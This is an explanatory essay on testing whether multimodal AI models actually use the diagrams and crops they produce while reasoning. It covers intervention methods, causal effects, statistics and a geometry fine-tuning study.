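# Do multimodal models use the drawings they make while reasoning?

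## What is interleaved reasoning, and what would it mean to use a drawing?

In interleaved reasoning, an AI model alternates text with pictures, or with code that draws pictures, before it answers. A model looking for a route through a maze may write a sentence about the layout, produce a copy of the maze with a red line through it, and then list the moves. Researchers often call this "thinking with images", and the survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares the pictures to a person's sketchpad. The comparison assumes that the model consults what it has drawn. But a model could also produce the same output by drawing the red line because its training examples had one at that point, and working out the moves from the original maze.

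### The models and how they learn

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, in this case text and images. Its core is a language model, which writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predicts each from everything before it. A visual encoder turns a picture into a row of vectors, called visual tokens, which join the text tokens in the sequence. *Interleaved-Modal Chain-of-Thought* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as the predominant one and contrasts it with unified models, which can also generate images.

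Chain-of-thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. At first these steps were only text, even when the question was about a picture. Gao and colleagues added pieces of the picture to the chain. At each line break, their method selected the visual tokens that the model was attending to most, 64 by default, and inserted them again. The method reused parts of the input picture and did not draw anything new.

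Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions. An interleaved example doesn't have to record anyone reasoning with a picture. In *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), a separate model received the question, the correct answer and the finished images, and wrote the text to go between them. It was instructed not to mention that the images came from elsewhere.

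In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces several solutions to a problem, a scoring rule grades each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend only on the final answer or also on the drawing.

### Four kinds of drawn step

A drawn step is any picture made during the reasoning. Systems differ in what makes the picture and whether it goes back to the model.

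**Crops and marks from a tool.** The model writes a short command, for instance to crop certain coordinates or draw a box round an object. Separate software carries out the command and returns the result, which enters the model's context (everything the model can use when it predicts the next token). Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* that the command itself carries information. A call to crop the lower-left region and inspect the handbag already specifies where to look and what to look for, before the cropped image arrives. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) describes a borderline case in which the tool is itself an image generator, which the model can ask in plain words for, say, another view of a scene.

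**Diagrams from code.** The model writes a program, and an interpreter renders it as a picture. Su and colleagues describe systems that pass the picture back to the model, but a system can also skip that step. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, trained a model to alternate deductions with scripts for GeoGebra, a geometry program. In their formula for interleaved reasoning, each new step depends on the pictures so far, but they describe the training contexts as interleaving text and code. The difference matters because a picture that never goes back to the model can affect later steps only through the text or code that describes it. If the script places a point at (4, 2), those coordinates stay in the context. But if two curves cross when the program runs and the script doesn't mention the crossing, the model can't look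 at the picture to find it.

**A unified model generates the picture itself.** *ThinkMorph* (Gu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model on about 24,000 interleaved examples. The model draws routes on mazes, reassembles scrambled jigsaws, boxes objects and highlights parts of charts. Special markers show where each image starts and ends. The image begins as random noise, which the model refines over 49 steps. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then encodes the finished picture back into its context and continues writing. Because no outside program does the drawing, a route the model draws through a maze isn't guaranteed to avoid the walls.

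**Latent visual tokens** are internal vectors that stand for an image during reasoning and never become pixels. They stay in the model's sequence, where later steps can access them, but a person reading the trace can't see them as images. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) trains them in two stages. The first pulls the vectors towards the encoding of a real picture that would help with the step. The second drops that requirement and grades only the text. Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) object in *Mental Imagery That Matters* that the first stage controls what the vectors resemble but does nothing to make later steps use them. In *Mull-Tokens* (2025), the vectors may carry information from text as well as from images, so they barely count as drawings.

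### One problem, two traces

A problem published by Zhang and colleagues shows what it would mean to use a drawing. A right-angled triangle has corners at the origin O, A (−2, 4) and B (−2, 0), and A lies on the parabola y = ax². Rotating the triangle 90° clockwise about O moves A to C and B to D. The side CD crosses the parabola at P, and the task is to find the coordinates of P.

Putting A into the equation gives 4 = 4a, so a = 1 and the curve is y = x². A clockwise quarter turn sends (x, y) to (y, −x), which puts C at (4, 2) and D at (0, 2). CD therefore lies on the line y = 2, which meets the curve where x² = 2. So x is √2 or −√2, and the solver has to choose between them.

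Suppose the model has already drawn the figure. In a figure-reading trace, it chooses x = √2 because P is in the first quadrant of the figure, which is also how the printed solution chooses. In an algebraic trace, it chooses x = √2 because CD runs from x = 0 to x = 4, so x cannot be negative. Both traces arrive at (√2, 2).

Suppose we replace the drawing with its mirror image, so that CD is to the left of the vertical axis and P is in the second quadrant, but leave the problem unchanged. A model that took the quadrant from the drawing will now answer −√2, while one that reasoned from the endpoints of CD will still answer √2, as it would if the drawing were blank.

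That is the difference causal reliance names: changing a drawn step, with the problem unchanged, changes what the model goes on to say or answer. In symbols, the model relies on a drawing d if, for some other drawing d′,

P(next step | problem, text so far, d) ≠ P(next step | problem, text so far, d′).

A drawn step is a working state if later steps rely on its content. In format imitation, a model reproduces when and how pictures appear in its training examples without relying on what they show. Both terms come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a geometry model to draw and blame format imitation for a loss of accuracy in that model.

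A model can rely on some parts of a drawing and not others. The figure-reading model takes the quadrant from the drawing and the number 2 from the algebra. If the drawing showed P on the correct side but CD at the wrong height, the model's answer might not change, and anyone who tested only that change would wrongly conclude that the model ignores its drawings.

The wording of a trace also doesn't show whether the model used its drawing. A model may write "from the figure" because the phrase is common in geometry solutions, when it had in effect already chosen the positive root. It could also have taken the quadrant from the figure supplied with the problem. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the general point that nothing guarantees the answer rests on the intermediate step alone while the original image stays in the context.

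A reader can also wrongly conclude that a drawing was not used. Another solution in Zhang and colleagues proves two lengths equal by extending a median of a triangle to twice its length and joining the new endpoint to the other corners. Every line of that proof follows from the givens and would be valid whatever diagram accompanied it. But looking at a diagram is a good way to come up with the idea of extending the median, and the written proof would not show that this had happened. Finding out whether the drawing was used requires altering it and seeing what changes.

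### Four questions about a drawing

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions that discussions of visual reasoning often conflate: whether the drawing is correct, whether it is relevant, whether it raises accuracy, and whether the model depends on it. It uses 1,200 problems and an outside program that carries out the edits a model requests.

A picture can be judged against the model's request or against the problem. Yan and colleagues ask whether it carries out the request. If a model asks for the triangle after an anticlockwise turn when the problem needs a different rotation, a picture of exactly that turn is faithful to the request but wrong for the problem.

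Relevance is whether what the model chose to draw would help solve the problem. An accurate plot of the parabola without the triangle, for example, wouldn't help it choose between the two roots. Another AI model graded one key step in each trace at 0, 0.5 or 1. The four tested models averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 for relevance but only about 0.6 for faithful drawing. This means the drawings were often flawed even though the models mostly asked for sensible ones, and some of the flaws may have come from the program that did the drawing.

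Usefulness is the gain in accuracy from having the drawn step, and it depends on what one compares. The model might otherwise reason in text alone, or it might plan a drawing that nobody carries out. Yan and colleagues ran both comparisons, and also returned deliberately corrupted pictures to see whether the models depended on them. On 100 questions about the attributes of objects in 3D scenes, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave these results:

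| What the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text reasoning only | 94% |
| Drawings planned but not carried out | 92% |
| Drawings carried out and returned | 91% |
| Corrupted drawings returned | 75% |

The drawings brought no gain over either alternative, so they were not useful here. Yet corrupting them lowered the score by 16 points, so the model did rely on them. This is one category and one model, and the gap is much smaller on most of the others, but one clear case is enough to show that a test of usefulness cannot replace a test of reliance.

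Accuracy could also rise without the model relying on a picture it has made. Luo and colleagues note that latent visual tokens may help a model by giving it more computation before it answers, or by shifting its attention over the input image, regardless of what the tokens contain.

Some of the field's vocabulary obscures the distinction. Lu and colleagues call a drawing causal if leaving it out lowers accuracy, decorative if accuracy stays about the same, and harmful if accuracy rises. These labels sort drawings by usefulness, but a model depends on a harmful drawing even though it lowers accuracy, and a drawing labeled decorative could in principle correct some answers and spoil as many others.

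### Why it matters

People read reasoning traces to check a model's work. Su and colleagues list this as an advantage of code-drawn diagrams, since a person can inspect, debug and correct the program. Gao and colleagues describe interleaved steps as easier to interpret than text alone. Both benefits require the trace to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true. If the model did not use the figure beside the algebraic solution, a teacher who finds no fault with that figure has learned nothing about why the model chose the positive root, and an error in the real reasoning would not show up in the drawing.

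Drawing also takes computing time. Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph took at most 1.1 seconds per question when it answered directly, and 17 to 73 seconds when it reasoned first. On route-planning puzzles, generating a single image took more than half of the total time. Crops take less computing time to make, but the model still has to process the extra pixels. When Shao and colleagues had a model's tools return a line of text instead of each picture, the time per question fell by 29 to 46%.

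## How can one test whether a later step depends on a drawing?

To test whether a later step causally depends on a drawing, a researcher changes the drawing partway through a solution and compares the model's next steps with those it produces when the drawing is unchanged. This test can miss real reliance, because a model may use a drawing closely and still be able to reach the same answer without it. It can also suggest reliance where there is none, because replacing the drawing with noise may disrupt a model that was not using any information from it.

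### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. Zhang and colleagues describe the intended route through a geometry solution as text → drawing → answer. Putting the problem first gives

problem (X) → text (T) → drawing (V) → answer (Y).

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, so the graph also has arrows that bypass the drawing, from the problem to the answer and from the text to the answer. The algebraic solution to the parabola problem uses only these arrows. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut in written reasoning about pictures, where a model may go straight from its internal features to an answer and then produce the chain of reasoning as a justification.

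An intervention sets V to something the researcher has chosen and leaves X and T alone. The notation do(V = v′) marks this. P(Y | X, T, do(V = v′)) describes the answers a model gives after someone has put v′ into its context, while P(Y | X, T, V = v′) describes its answers in the runs where it happened to draw v′ itself. The model relies on its drawing if the do-version differs for some pair of drawings. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, turn this into a number for models that crop photographs. Their "visual effect" is

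VE = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T],

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In other words, it is the average accuracy with altered crops minus the average accuracy with the original ones.

### Removing, corrupting, swapping and supplying a drawing

**Removing the drawing** is the simplest test and the weakest. If the answer changes, something about the drawing step mattered, but perhaps not what the picture showed. Removal also takes away the computation that the model does over the picture's visual tokens, and it leaves phrases such as "as the figure shows" referring to nothing. Substituting a blank picture of the same size avoids the loss of computation. Yan and colleagues instead kept the model's written request for a drawing and withheld only the result. But they also told the model that nobody would carry out its requests, so the conditions with and without the drawing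 differed in their instructions too.

A removal score can rank models in the wrong order. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found this with written reasoning. They blocked a model's access to its own chain of thought and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, one model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 89.4% of the time and another did so 54.3% of the time. The first model's answers shifted less when its chain of thought was blocked.

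**Corruption** leaves a picture in place but damages what it shows. Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the photograph, shifting and resizing the box until it barely overlapped the original. They also tried replacing crops with random noise, and masking the object the question was about while keeping the crop's position, scale and resolution. Yan and colleagues instructed an image editor to alter the evidence that mattered for the problem while keeping the picture natural-looking. Because the context still contains a picture, a changed answer is stronger evidence that the picture's content matters than it is after removal. It still doesn't show that the model had interpreted that content correctly, since an input such as noise may simply disrupt its reasoning.

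**Swapping** replaces the drawing with a valid drawing of a different state. This gives stronger evidence because the researcher can predict which answer the new drawing implies. The mirror image of the parabola figure implies −√2, and a red line along another open path in a maze implies a particular list of moves. A model confused by the swap might answer incorrectly, but it would rarely list the moves for that path. The test is more informative when there are many possible answers, because a confused model choosing between two square roots would give −√2 about half the time by chance.

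A swapped drawing usually contradicts the problem, however, and a model may detect the contradiction and rely on the problem statement instead. Its answer would then be the same as if it had never processed the drawing. A researcher can avoid this by using a problem with more than one good solution. If a maze has two equally good routes to the exit and the model drew the upper one, the researcher can substitute a drawing of the lower one. The new drawing is also correct, so it doesn't contradict the problem, and the model's moves show which drawing it followed.

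**Supplying a perfect drawing** answers a different question: whether the model could use a good drawing if it had one. It separates failures to draw well from failures to use the drawing. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) ran a version of this test with a stated fact instead of a picture. The models saw a scene and had to work out its state after a series of changes described in text. Asked separately about the starting state, Qwen3.5-9B reported it correctly in 100 of 160 cases, but it got the final state wrong in 50 of those 100. When the prompt included the correct starting state, it solved all 50.

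The smaller Qwen3.5-4B recovered only 35 of its 64 failures. If a model's answers vary between runs, it will correct some failures on a second attempt whatever the researcher supplies. Luck cannot explain 50 out of 50, but ruling it out for 35 out of 64 requires a comparison with plain retries. Zhang and Lu did include a different control, on questions about spatial relations. Putting the same value into the context as an irrelevant entry did not bring the same benefit as supplying it as the starting state of the problem.

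A good result on this test doesn't show that a model uses its own flawed drawings. The test can also be too easy, as when a maze already has the whole route marked and the model only has to read off the moves.

### Direct and total effect

A drawing can affect the answer directly, or it can affect the text that the model writes next, which then affects the answer. This distinction comes from the study of causation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates it with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, so the pill lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy. The pill's total effect combines both influences, and its direct effect is its effect on the risk of clots when pregnancy is held constant.

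Suppose a user asks a model for the color of a handbag in a street photograph. The model crops the bag, writes "The handbag is red" and answers "red". A researcher then swaps the crop for one that shows a green bag. If the sentence about the red handbag stays in the context, the model will probably still answer "red", because that sentence already states the color. If the researcher lets the model rewrite everything after the crop, it may write "The handbag is green" and answer "green".

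Call the original crop v and the replacement v′, and let S(v) be the text that the model writes after seeing v. Then Y(v′, S(v)) is the answer when the model has the new crop but the old text. The average effects on whatever we measure about the answer are

- total effect: E[Y(v′, S(v′))] − E[Y(v, S(v))]
- direct effect: E[Y(v′, S(v))] − E[Y(v, S(v))]
- indirect effect: E[Y(v, S(v′))] − E[Y(v, S(v))].

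If Y is 1 when the model answers "green" and 0 otherwise, the handbag example has a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. The indirect effect, which we would measure by leaving the red crop in place and inserting the sentence about a green bag, is probably also 1. A small direct effect therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the crop, because the model may have read it once, put the result into words and not needed the picture again.

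The visual effect that Liu and colleagues measure is a direct effect, because they hold all the text fixed, including what the model wrote after the crop. Yan and colleagues let the model continue from the corrupted picture, which gives something closer to a total effect, so the two kinds of result aren't directly comparable.

The direct effect also depends on which text stays fixed. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but it does have one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. In the handbag example, replacing "The handbag is red" with "I have now looked at the crop" could change the direct effect from 0 to 1.

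In medicine, to hold each patient's aspirin intake at the level it would have been without the drug, a researcher would have to observe the same person both with and without the drug, which is seldom possible. It is easy to make this kind of comparison with a model, because the researcher can save the context, change the picture and run the model again.

A test can hold text fixed by keeping only the words, or by also keeping the internal vectors the model stored for them. A model stores these vectors for every token it has processed, and the vectors for a sentence about a picture carry information from that picture. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the stored vectors for the image but kept those for the text, so traces of the old image could survive in the text's vectors. The experiment in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*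 (2026) changed the image and recomputed everything, which kept the words but not their old vectors. Both experiments altered the image supplied with the problem, but swapping a drawn step requires the same choice.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 problems with its own drawings. A researcher corrupts the drawings, and 80 right answers become wrong while 70 wrong answers become right.

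| | Right after corruption | Wrong after corruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| **Wrong before** | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| **Total** | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 60% to 59%, but the outcome changes on 150 problems, or 15%. Liu and colleagues report both the net effect and the total flip rate. The net effect is the share of answers corrected minus the share spoiled, here 7% − 8% = −1%. The total flip rate is the sum of those shares, here 15%.

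The drawings were only slightly useful, since accuracy was about one point higher with them than with corrupted ones. To measure how much the model relied on them, we need the share of answers that changed. The 15% figure may be too low, because it counts only changes between right and wrong. If the model also switched from one wrong answer to another on 60 of the 330 problems it got wrong both times, it changed its answer on 210 problems, or 21%.

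McNemar's test, which Liu and colleagues apply to their results, is a standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no outcomes on the same problems. It ignores the 850 problems whose outcome stayed the same and checks whether the other 150 split more unevenly than chance would allow. With b = 80 and c = 70, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 10² / 150 ≈ 0.67,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.41. That is, if flips in each direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 41% of the time. So there is no good evidence that corruption lowers accuracy. This says nothing about whether the model relied on its drawings, since the test would give the same verdict on any even split, however many answers had changed.

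Now suppose corrupting the drawings spoils 10 answers and corrects none. The net loss is again 1 point, but the exact form of the test gives p ≈ 0.002, even though only 1% of outcomes changed. A researcher who looked only at p-values would conclude that the drawings mattered when 10 outcomes changed but not when 150 did.

The 150 flips don't establish reliance either. Many models choose their words partly at random, so some answers would change even if the researcher reran the model with the original drawings. If such a rerun also flips 150 outcomes, the count gives no evidence that corrupting the drawings had an effect. If it flips only 40, randomness doesn't explain most of the 150.

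McNemar's test also works for this comparison. Each problem gets a first run, a rerun with the same drawing and a run with the corrupted drawing. Suppose 25 problems flip in both the rerun and the corrupted run. That leaves 125 that flip only after corruption and 15 that flip only in the rerun. The statistic is 110² / 140 ≈ 86, far beyond what chance would produce. All three runs should share the same text up to the drawing, so that the count excludes differences that arose before it.

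Yan and colleagues found that corrupting the pictures changed between 33% and 54% of answers, depending on the model, but some of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Turning off random sampling reduces this variation but may not remove it. The image-swap experiment in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* had careful baselines. Restarting the model from a saved point with nothing changed reproduced the original wording in 68 of 96 cases under one condition and 74 of 93 under another, though the final answer matched in all but four cases overall. Replacing an image's vectors with newly computed ones for the same image made no difference in any of the 59 cases checked, so the replacement procedure itself did no damage.

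### Other reasons why an answer changes or stays the same

Replacing a drawing with random noise could disrupt a model even if it takes nothing specific from its drawings, because noise is unlike almost anything in its training data. One can control for this by comparing a change that matters to the answer with an equally large change that doesn't. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* used such a control, recoloring an object that had no bearing on the count the model had to give. Yan and colleagues wrote an instruction for altering only the background of a picture but did not use it in their reported experiments, so some of the accuracy their models lost may come from receiving an edited picture, regardless of what the edit changed.

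An alteration can also leave the right evidence in the picture, which makes the model's reliance on the drawing look weaker than it is. When Yan and colleagues had people inspect 120 of their altered pictures, only 68 had no failures on five checks, which included whether the relevant content was now wrong and whether the picture still looked plausible.

**Redundant information.** The test can miss a drawing that the model uses if the same information is available elsewhere. The handbag is in both the original photograph and the crop, so a model that normally reads the color from the crop might use the photograph when the crop is replaced with noise, and give the same answer. The text can also give away the color, since a request to "inspect the red handbag" already contains it.

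To find hidden reliance of this kind, a researcher can vary both the photograph and the crop. If the model succeeds with either one alone and fails without both, each can substitute for the other. But success with the crop alone shows only that the model can use the crop, not that it does so when the photograph is available. Swapping in a different crop is more informative, because a green crop beside a photograph of a red bag forces the model to favor one of them.

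If a model can solve many of a benchmark's problems from the words alone, corrupting its drawings will change few answers, and the average will be a poor guide to the problems where a drawing could matter. To filter out problems that don't need a picture, Yan and colleagues had one model write a detailed caption for each image and another try to answer five times from the question and caption, without seeing the image. They discarded any problem that the second model solved at least three times. They also rewrote most multiple-choice questions so that a model had to produce its own answer, which makes guessing and elimination harder.

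The filter selects problems for which the supplied image matters, but solving them may not require a drawing. For example, a model may have to look at a photograph to count the people in it, but gain nothing from a copy with the people circled.

### Conditional mutual information

Some researchers measure dependence with a quantity from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The conditional mutual information between a drawing and an answer is

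I(V; Y | X, T) = H(Y | X, T) − H(Y | X, T, V).

This is how much the drawing reduces our uncertainty about the answer when we already know the problem and the text. Suppose that, from the same problem and text, a model draws CD on the right half the time and on the left half the time. If it always answers √2 when CD is on the right and −√2 when CD is on the left, the quantity is 1 bit. If it answers √2 regardless of the drawing, the quantity is 0. The quantity measures dependence, not usefulness, since the model that follows its drawing is wrong half the time.

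Zhang and colleagues use this quantity to define what they think supervised fine-tuning fails to teach. They argue that in expert solutions, the drawing provides much information about the answer that the text does not. In a model that learns only to reproduce such solutions, the drawing and the answer may be nearly independent given the text. This is a mathematical description of format imitation, which they present as part of a theoretical argument.

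Observing a model gives weaker evidence of how much its answers depend on its drawings than intervening does, partly because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It draws well on 90% of the easy problems and answers 90% of them correctly, while both rates are 30% on the hard ones. Suppose also that within each group the drawing has no influence on the answer. The model then makes 120 good drawings, 90 of them (75%) followed by a right answer, and 80 bad drawings, 30 of them (37.5%) followed by a right answer. The success rate is twice as high with good drawings, even though swapping good drawings for bad ones would not change the answers.

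Researchers can solve this problem by sampling many drawings from exactly the same context, provided they can see all of it. The model has no other memory, so any remaining link between the drawing and the answer must come from the drawing's effect on the answer. But part of the reasoning is hidden in many commercial models, and a decision made there could affect both the drawing and the answer.

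The opposite error is also possible. If a model always draws the same figure for a given problem, the drawing adds no information about its answer, so the conditional mutual information is 0. The model might still follow a different figure if someone gave it one. Tools make this common. Once the text includes the command to crop certain coordinates, the crop is determined, so the measured dependence is 0 whether or not the model looks at the result. Only an intervention can change the picture while keeping the command the same. Jia and colleagues make the same point about written reasoning, arguing that transcripts can in principle show whether a chain of thought determines the answer, but not whether the model needs it.

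### Faithful traces and accurate ones

Research on visual reasoning uses "faithful" in more than one sense. Uppaal and colleagues call a step visually faithful if what it says about the image is true. They have another model label each step as perception or reasoning and then check the perception steps against the picture. In the terms used here, this tests accuracy. They give examples of correct answers that follow false descriptions and wrong answers that follow true ones.

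An accurate figure doesn't make the trace faithful if the algebraic solution never uses it. A trace can also be faithful but mistaken, as when a model draws CD on the wrong side and concludes from the figure that x = −√2. A teacher could find that mistake by looking at the drawing.

Judging the pictures in a finished trace can't show whether the trace is faithful. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a crop supported the model's answer, and whether GPT-4o could answer the question from the crop alone. A crop may pass both checks even if the model that made it took the answer from the original photograph, so they use the checks alongside interventions.

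A trace can be unfaithful even when the answer causally depends on the drawing. For example, the model may also rely on a hint in the prompt that it never mentions. Changing the drawing would still change the answer, but the trace would omit part of what led to the answer.

Accuracy scores also can't replace a test of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for written reasoning, found only a weak association between whether an answer was correct and whether the reasoning behind it was faithful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, reached a similar result using conditional mutual information. For each written step, they identified the earlier steps that logically support it and measured how much the model's prediction also depended on the rest of the chain. They count this extra dependence as unfaithful because the written argument doesn't account for it.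 On mathematical and multi-step questions, greater extra dependence at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but its association with correctness was weak or inconsistent.

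## Why did accuracy fall when a geometry model was trained to draw?

Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a model to solve geometry problems in text and another to alternate text with code that draws diagrams. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy that drew solved 62.48% of the test problems, while the text-only copy solved 68.13%. The researchers attribute the gap to format imitation, meaning that the model had learned where diagrams go in a solution but did not reason from them. They did not test this directly, because they never removed or altered a diagram to see whether the answer changed. Alternating between proof and code might be harder than writing a proof, whether or not the model uses its diagrams. The model may also have relied on its diagrams but drawn many of them incorrectly.

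### The experiment

Both copies started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 8 billion parameters. The drawings were GeoGebra scripts. The problems came from Faire-Bench, a new dataset of 7,989 school problems, with 4,643 for supervised fine-tuning, 2,321 for reinforcement learning and 1,025 for testing. Slightly more than half were plane geometry, and the rest involved graphs of functions or analytic geometry. About 69% were at middle-school level.

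Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a step-by-step solution and a drawing script for each problem. Zhang and colleagues discarded wrong solutions and scripts that failed to run, then applied three filters. One compared the rendered picture with the diagram in the problem, another checked that the script and the written solution described the same construction, and the last tested geometric relations in GeoGebra, such as whether two lines were perpendicular. Human experts reviewed what was left. The drawings the model learned from were therefore nearly all correct.

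SFT made two passes over its examples. RL then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's score with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. Each group had seven solutions. Zhang and colleagues presented the resulting model, Faire ("functional alignment for interleaved reasoning"), in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

| Training | Text only | Text and drawing code | Gap |
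|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.13% | 62.48% | −5.65 points |
| SFT, then RL | 71.21% | 74.83% | +3.62 points |

Before any of this training, the model scored 59.71%. Interleaved SFT raised its accuracy by 2.8 points and text-only SFT raised it by 8.4, so the "fall" is a smaller gain from learning to draw than from training on text alone. The untrained model's drawings also received a score, so it was presumably drawing when it got 59.71%, and it might have done better or worse in text alone.

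### How reliable are the gaps?

If we treat the scores as independent samples of 1,025 answers, the gap after SFT is about 2.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap after RL is about 1.85 standard errors, which would occur by chance roughly 6% of the time. The evidence that drawing lowered accuracy after SFT is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised it after RL. The evidence that RL changed the gap is stronger than either, since the gap moved by 9.3 points, or about 3.2 standard errors.

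These figures are approximate because both models answered the same problems. After RL, the interleaved model solved about 37 more problems than the text-only one. A paired test such as McNemar's would also put the gap at about 1.85 standard errors if the two models had different outcomes on 400 problems, but at 2.6 if they differed on only 200. Zhang and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell how many problems the models differed on.

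A paired test would still not account for randomness in training. A second run could easily give a different score, because what a model learns depends on the order of the examples and the solutions it samples during RL. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their two SFT scores also don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,025. One published score is 68.13%, but 698 correct answers would be 68.10% and 699 would be 68.20%. The score could be an average over several runs, or it could leave out a few problems, but the paper doesn't explain it.

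A larger uncertainty is that the paper does not describe the text-only training data. The fairest comparison would use the same 4,643 solutions with the scripts removed and phrases such as "from the figure" reworded to make sense without them. If the text-only solutions came from another source or were filtered differently, some of the 5.65 points could be due to differences in the quality of the examples.

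### Distributional and functional alignment

Zhang and colleagues call it distributional alignment when a model's output resembles its training examples, and functional alignment when the drawings serve the deductions that follow them. They argue that SFT produces only distributional alignment. Write T₁ for the text before a drawing V, T₂ for the text after it, Y for the answer and X for the problem. SFT increases the sum

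log π(T₁ | X) + log π(V | T₁, X) + log π(T₂, Y | T₁, V, X),

where π is the probability that the model assigns. They argue that this training leaves the answer nearly independent of the drawing, given the text.

That would explain why drawing brings no benefit. To explain why it does harm, they add that a faulty drawing acts as noise, and they express this as an inequality between entropies:

H(Y | T₁, V, X) ≥ H(Y | T₁, X) + δ, with δ > 0.

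In words, the model is less certain of the answer when it has the drawing than when it doesn't.

If both sides refer to the same model's distribution, the inequality cannot hold. The entropy with the drawing equals the entropy without it minus the conditional mutual information I(V; Y | T₁, X), which is never negative, so on average knowing the drawing cannot raise the uncertainty. The two halves of the explanation also conflict, because if the model ignores its drawings completely, the mutual information is 0, the two entropies are equal and δ must be 0.

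A particular drawing can make the model less certain of its answer, but its drawings cannot do so on average. Suppose that in the parabola problem from the opening section, the model draws the side CD correctly in 80% of runs and then always answers √2. In the other 20% its figure is muddled, and it answers √2 or −√2 equally often. It therefore answers √2 in 90% of all runs, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropy rises to 1 bit after a muddled figure and falls to 0 after a correct one, so the average after drawing is 0.2 bits.

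The inequality could hold if its two sides came from different models, one that draws and one that doesn't. It would also make sense if it were about prediction loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the model gives √2, the correct answer, a probability of 90% without a drawing and 10% after a mirror-image drawing. Its entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, because it is as certain of the wrong answer after the drawing as it was of the right one before. Its prediction loss rises from 0.15 bits to 3.3 bits. The prediction-loss reading fits the drop in accuracy, but the model in this example went wrong because it followed its drawing, which is causal reliance, the opposite of format imitation.

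Another geometry study also shows that certainty and accuracy don't always rise and fall together. In *Thinking with Constructions*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models correct auxiliary lines, such as a segment joining two points of the figure, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own words. When the line was both described in words and drawn in a diagram, accuracy rose from 23.68% to 24.90%, but perplexity also rose, from 1.1250 to 1.1350. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy only when they compared conditions with the same kinds of input, such as a diagram with ordinary lines and one with the new lines in red.

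### Could SFT have taught the dependence?

The SFT objective does not favor copying the surface form of the examples over making answers depend on the drawings. The sum above is highest, on average, when the model's distribution matches that of the training examples. If the answers in those examples depend on the drawings, a perfectly fitted model's answers would too. The failure must therefore come from an imperfect fit.

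One possible cause is too little training data. With 4,643 examples, a model may learn the regular wording of GeoGebra scripts long before it learns which detail of a figure it needs for the next deduction. In the parabola solution, the model needs the figure only to determine the sign of x, but the script takes many tokens to write. Learning to write the script therefore improves the training objective much more than learning to read the sign from the figure. This would be format imitation as Zhang and colleagues describe it, but training on more examples or giving more weight to the tokens that depend on the figure might fix it without RL.

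Accuracy may also have fallen because the model has to work from its own drawings at test time. In the training examples, every deduction follows a drawing that has passed the filters, so the model never learns what to do after a bad one. If it learned to rely on the figure but can't yet draw well, it would carry its drawing mistakes into the answer. RL could fix this, because the model then continues from its own drawings and receives a lower score when the answer is wrong. Under this explanation, the model used its drawings all along, even when accuracy fell.

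### The three verifiers and the reward

Zhang and colleagues assign one automatic check, or verifier, to each part of the path text → drawing → answer. Each verifier gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

- The semantic verifier covers the step from text to drawing. It turns the script into a list of points, lines and relations, and a language model compares the list with the written solution.
- The formal verifier covers the drawing itself. It runs the script in GeoGebra and tests statements such as "these three points are collinear".
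- The visual verifier covers the step from drawing to answer. A vision-language model looks at the rendered picture and rejects it if, for example, lines are disconnected or labels are illegible.

The reward for a solution is

R = 1[Y = Y*] + β(C_geo + C_perc + C_sem),

where 1[Y = Y*] is 1 if the answer is correct, the three C terms are the results of the formal, visual and semantic checks, and β sets their weight. Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as gated, so that a solution earns credit for its drawing only if the answer is correct and the script runs. The two versions differ for a wrong answer with a perfect drawing, which earns 3β under the formula and nothing under the gate.

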